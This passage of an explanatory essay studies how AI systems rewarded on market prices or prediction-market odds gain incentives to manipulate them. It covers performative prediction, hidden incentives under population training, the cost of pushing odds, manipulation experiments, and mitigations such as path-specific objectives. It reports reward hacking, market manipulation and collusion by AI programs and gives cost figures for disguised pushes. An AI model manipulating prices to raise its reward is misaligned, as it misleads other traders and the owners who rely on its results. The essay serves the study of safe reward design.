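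The law applies less directly to cash, because cash is usually what the owner wants. A program that manipulates a market to earn cash serves its owner at other people's expense, as the cartels in Vending-Bench did, but one that inflates the value of its holdings may leave its owner with overpriced assets. Owners therefore have a selfish reason to correct a goal based on the value of holdings, but may need outside pressure to correct one based on cash.

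*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for when a system could have an incentive to control something. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the system's decision, through that thing, to the system's reward. All three goals meet this test, because trades affect the price and the price affects the reward.

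The test uses only the diagram's structure, so it can't show how strong the incentive is. A program paid in cash has the same kind of chain whether its effect on the price costs it 40 or earns it 60. The test also leaves out side effects. The program that sold futures so quickly in May 2010 kept selling as the price fell, although the fund using it gained nothing from the fall.

### Forecasts that move prices

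A program can influence a price without trading if people act on its forecasts. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, a term Perdomo and co-authors introduced in 2020. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives two market examples: stock price models that guide traders, and the property company Zillow's house price estimates, which affect what houses sell for.

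The idea is older than machine learning. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that any influential economic forecast would make itself wrong by changing what people did. Three scholars later replied that a forecast can still come true if it accounts for its own effect. Such a forecast exists as long as the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

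Ordinary training minimizes a model's error on a fixed set of data. Performative prediction instead considers the error on the data that the model helps to create:

$$\text{PR}(f) = E_{z\sim D(f)}\big[\ell(z;f)\big],$$

where $D(f)$ is the distribution of outcomes once people use model $f$, and $\ell$ is the model's error on outcome $z$. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this the performative risk.

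Suppose a share would trade at 100 without a forecast, and investors move the price nine tenths of the way from 100 to a popular model's forecast. A forecast of 110 produces a price of 109, so the model raises the price by 9 but is off by only 1. If its developers retrain it on the new price, it predicts 109 next, and the price becomes 108.1. After ten rounds of retraining, it still predicts about 103.5. A model rewarded only for accuracy would do best by forecasting 100, but a small extra reward for a high price could lead it to forecast 110 because it would lose so little accuracy.

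*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence events, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may be accurate because it makes depositors withdraw their money. Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy therefore doesn't ensure that its forecasts have good effects.

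*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law. In the share price example, the model shifts the price even if nobody rewards it for the price level.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors whose AI systems learn from prices that the systems' earlier predictions affected. They estimate that this feedback, combined with similar signals across the systems, makes losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. The estimate is uncertain because they infer the feedback from how long prices stay away from underlying values, which could have other causes. They acknowledge that a causal estimate would require an outside event that disrupted the AI predictions.

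### Incentives that training hides

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study programs that could improve their scores by changing the data they receive. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift. One of their examples is raising the value of an asset one owns by publicly predicting that it will rise.

An incentive can exist without a program learning to follow it. Krueger and colleagues call it hidden if the training method prevents the program from discovering that the behavior pays. They tested how reliably an incentive stays hidden with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move:

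| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues trained programs to maximize only the current reward in a game where cooperating lowers that reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The programs should therefore always have defected. Cooperating in this game resembles paying to move a price and profiting later.

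Simple programs did defect, but the result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each was still trained on its immediate reward. Selection favored programs whose earlier moves happened to help them later.

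A trading firm that keeps its most profitable programs and drops the rest selects in a similar way. Each program might optimize over too short a period to learn that pushing a price brings profit later, but the firm could still end up with programs that push prices.

Even without selection, Q-learning programs that gave no weight to future rewards cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. They seldom changed their moves, so when they cooperated, they had usually cooperated on the previous move too. They therefore credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had earned.

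Krueger and colleagues proposed moving programs between copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefits the next program. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game, though it remained as high as 20% with small populations and frequent selection. The method didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommendation service. In finance, a firm could rotate its programs among shares, but it would have to judge each program on short-term results, which are mostly noise.

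### Deciding by market odds

Moving a price becomes more valuable if people use that price to make decisions. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and betting markets would determine which policies to adopt. Traders would bet on the level of welfare with and without a proposed policy, and the government would adopt the policy if the market prices implied that it would increase welfare. A company could choose between projects in the same way.

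The cost of manipulating such a market depends on its rules. Many prediction markets use an automated market maker that always quotes odds. In a logarithmic market scoring rule, which Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, describe, a trader who moves the odds from $p$ to $q$ receives

$$b\ln\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ if the event happens,} \qquad b\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

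A negative amount is a loss. The constant $b$ sets how much money it takes to move the odds. The table uses $b=1000$ and starting odds of 50%. It assumes that 50% is the true chance and that nobody trades in the opposite direction.

| New odds | Most the trader can lose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 105 | 5 |
| 60% | 223 | 20 |
| 70% | 511 | 87 |
| 80% | 916 | 223 |
| 90% | 1,609 | 511 |

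To raise the odds to 80%, a trader pays 916 for shares that return 1,386 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. An AI system that cares only about its expected total will do better by buying the shares if its reward for raising the odds is more than 223. An honest trader who believed the true chance was 80% would make the same purchase and expect a profit of 193, so an observer can't tell the buyer's motive from the purchase alone.

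Small pushes are especially cheap. Raising the odds by 5 percentage points has an expected cost of 5, while raising them by 30 points costs 45 times as much. A system that earns 10 for each point would gain most by pushing the odds to about 71%. It would still gain from a small push if the reward were much smaller. A larger $b$ raises all these costs in proportion, but it also increases how much the market's operator could lose.

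When two policies are almost tied, a very small change in price can change the decision. Suppose market prices imply a 51% chance of meeting a welfare target with a new policy and a 50% chance without it. Someone could lower the first figure to 49% at an expected cost of less than 1. If the original prices were accurate, this does little damage to welfare, since the policies were nearly equal. But the decision could be worth millions to a company that benefits from one of the policies.

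Futarchy has a further weakness because it normally cancels bets that depend on a policy the government doesn't adopt. An opponent could bet heavily that the policy would do badly, cause the government to reject it, and get the money back. Traders who correct the odds also get their money back if the policy is rejected, so they risk little but earn nothing.

### Whether other traders correct the odds

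When a manipulator pushes the odds, another trader can expect to profit by moving them back. In the example with $b=1000$, a trader who moves the odds from 80% back to 50% expects to gain the 223 that the manipulator expects to lose. To keep the odds at 80%, the manipulator would have to pay again after every correction.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that a manipulator can make a market more accurate. In their model, the other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they correct for the average effect, so if they expect a push of 5 points, they subtract 5. If the manipulator actually pushes by 0 or 10 points, the price is off by 5. But the chance to profit from such errors encourages others to research the question and trade on what they find.

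Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* argues that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if everyone else's behavior stays the same. But the known possibility of manipulation attracts informed traders, so prices can be more accurate on average. Hanson adds that the theory rests on assumptions and doesn't guarantee this result.

Huang and Shoham object that the other traders in the model know the average and the spread of the manipulator's possible targets. They also point out that the result concerns average accuracy and doesn't cover market scoring rules. In their own model, an honest trader ignores a known manipulator who trades first. If the honest trader suspects nothing, the manipulator does best by acting like someone with the strongest possible evidence. Publishing an AI system's reward could therefore help other traders discount its trades, if they can tell which trades it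 made.

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 experiment in which Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested market manipulation in a laboratory. An asset had three possible values. Half the traders knew that one of these was wrong and half knew that another was wrong, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. Some traders received a bonus for a higher median price. The others allowed for this bias, and the manipulation didn't work.

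Those manipulators still lost money on bad trades. Deck and colleagues removed that restraint by paying manipulators only when people watching the market made bad forecasts. The asset in their market was worth either 0 or 100. Ordinary traders had clues that were right two thirds of the time, while the manipulators knew the true value. The manipulators destroyed the market's usefulness and misled the forecasters, although the unfilled offers remained informative.

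Deck and colleagues deliberately favored the manipulators and ran only one session of each version, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. Still, an AI system rewarded only for the odds, while someone else covered its trading losses, would resemble these manipulators more than those in the 2006 test.

The best evidence from working markets comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where traders bet with a currency that they could convert into donations to charity. In each market, they raised the odds by 5 percentage points, lowered them by 5, or did nothing, choosing at random. The initial gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets shrank slowly:

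| Time after the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the bets caused the lasting differences. If an AI system had placed the bets and been rewarded for the odds a week later, about three quarters of the change it caused would have remained. Automated programs that look for mistaken prices did a large share of the trading on the site, but they didn't undo the changes.

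Rasooly and Rozzi give two reasons why prices might not fully recover. Some traders treat the new odds as information and change their own beliefs. Others disagree with the odds but have limited money and don't want to risk too much of it. In their simulation of 11 cautious traders, prices recovered only about 40% of the way even though nobody learned from the odds.

The gap closed faster in markets with more traders. After a week, it had closed by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the rest. It had closed by 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus covered the same question and by 23% elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance.

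The markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency, or two dollars, to move by 5 points. The results are therefore weak evidence about markets where traders bet millions. A follow-up in 110 markets with real money gave broadly similar results, but moving the odds by 4 points cost only about $16 on average. Larger price moves might also fade faster because they look less plausible.

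A determined trader can have some effect in a bigger market. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in Intrade's betting market on the 2012 US presidential election. They found evidence that a well-funded trader had made a sustained attempt to manipulate the market, with modest success, although the market's forecasts remained accurate.

Suspected manipulation can also damage decisions without moving the odds. In the experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), people who suspected manipulation underused the information in prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

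### Taking the program's influence out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) includes the market price of an asset among the things that a system should have no incentive to influence. Its method scores each action as if the action had not affected the price.

The paper illustrates the idea with a simple world in which a person blocks a short path to an ice cream. Taking the long path earns a reward of only 1 because the ice cream melts. A normal program pushes the person into a river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. Under the new method, each action is scored as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the program takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the program takes the short path. A trading program with this kind of goal could profit from a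 price movement that others caused but would have no incentive to cause one.

The simplest version values everything at its price before the program acted. This removes the incentive to raise the price, but it also removes the reward for prediction. A program that buys at 100 because it correctly expects the price to reach 120 gets no credit, because the score still uses 100. Updating the starting price every day restores some credit, but it also restores the incentive to raise the price, because Monday's purchases affect the price used on Tuesday. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a fixed starting value only where little change is likely.

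A more flexible version subtracts an estimate of the program's effect from the final price, but the estimate has to be accurate. In the closing-price example, the recorded gain was 40 times the overpayment. If the estimate were 20% too low, the remaining gain would still be eight times the overpayment. If it were too high, the program could gain by selling, because the score would add back more than its sales had taken off the price. A program trained on this reward would also tend to find the trades for which the estimate was most wrong.

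Better data wouldn't fully solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify the effect they want to remove over more than one step. Designers would have to rely on extra assumptions or on a simulator, whose traders may not react like real ones.

Designers could reward a trading program based on an independent appraiser's estimate of what its holdings are worth, instead of their market price. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar solution for a system that recommends posts. If the system were rewarded for actual clicks, it could increase them by changing users' opinions, so designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts.

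The program would then have a reason to buy whatever the appraiser overvalues. It may also influence the appraiser indirectly, since appraisals often rely on the recent prices of similar assets. Everitt and colleagues warn that their click model must not reflect changes in opinion that the system causes. An appraisal model retrained on prices that the program has moved would have the flaw they warn against.

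For a betting market, designers could reward the system when the event happens instead of for the odds. This removes the benefit of misleading traders, but the reward may arrive years later, and the system might be able to influence the event itself.

None of these methods suits an AI system that is supposed to raise a share price by running a company well. Removing the system's whole effect on the price would also remove the reward for good management. Its designers would need to separate real improvements from misleading ones, and they had hoped to use the share price to avoid making that judgment themselves.

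Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behavior. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues' study. The method slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but interests still drifted because users became more interested in whatever they saw. A trading program with no reason to move prices can still move them by accident, so it needs ordinary limits on how fast it trades.

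### Limiting trades and training

Size limits prevent a single large push, but a program can make several smaller ones. Under the logarithmic rule, moving the odds from 50% to 80% in six steps of 5 points costs exactly as much as moving them in one step of 30 points. A limit therefore helps only if something happens between the steps, such as other traders moving the odds back.

Huang and Shoham simulated a market that limited how far each trade could move the odds and in which nobody suspected a manipulator. Honest traders usually stopped pushing the odds once they matched their evidence, while the manipulator kept going. If trading continued, the final odds were still distorted, but stopping the market when only one trader was still pushing reduced the error by up to 90%. The method worked less well when honest traders also had strong evidence for high odds, because they then behaved much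 like the manipulator. A manipulator who knew about the stopping rule might also push less at first to avoid standing out.

Training on recorded prices also keeps a program from learning to move the market, but Krueger and colleagues think this kind of protection may be brittle, because it hides the incentive without removing it. The incentive can reappear if the program keeps learning after it starts trading, or if its owner selects programs by their live results. A language model may not need to learn manipulation by trading, since its training text probably describes it. A program trained on recorded data also learns too little about the cost of its own trades, which could make it trade too fast.

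For goals based on holdings, the most direct improvement is to reward the program only for cash from completed sales, because selling usually cancels the gain from a raised price. This would still reward schemes that produce real cash, including spoofing and learned collusion. Designers could also penalize suspicious patterns, but as with Byrd's recognizer, the program may learn a method that the detector misses.

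### Where trading is a poor guide

In a financial market, traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price, but an AI system's reward may depend on a price that nobody has much reason to correct. For example, a company might run an internal betting market on whether a project will finish on time, with a dozen employees and small prizes. If an AI system working on the project is rewarded based on the odds, the employees may not find it worthwhile to bet against it, and they may assume it has better information than they do.

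The law also provides less protection outside finance. The laws discussed in the previous section were written for securities, futures and similar contracts, and may not cover an internal prediction market or a play-money website. The company running such a market would have to write its own rules and notice when a system broke them.

In other ways, the trading evidence may exaggerate the danger. The programs in most of the experiments could do little except trade, and several of the simulated markets were unusually easy to move. An AI system that handles customer service for a large company has almost no influence on the company's share price. Rewarding the system for that price would mostly add noise to its training, and it would be unlikely to learn anything from the reward, including how to manipulate the price.

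A system with broader powers might have better ways to move a price than any trading program. It could write the reports that investors read, decide when to release bad news, or cut spending on research to increase this year's profit. Executives with share-based pay have an incentive to do the same things, so experience with executive pay may be a better guide to how such a system would behave than experiments with order books.
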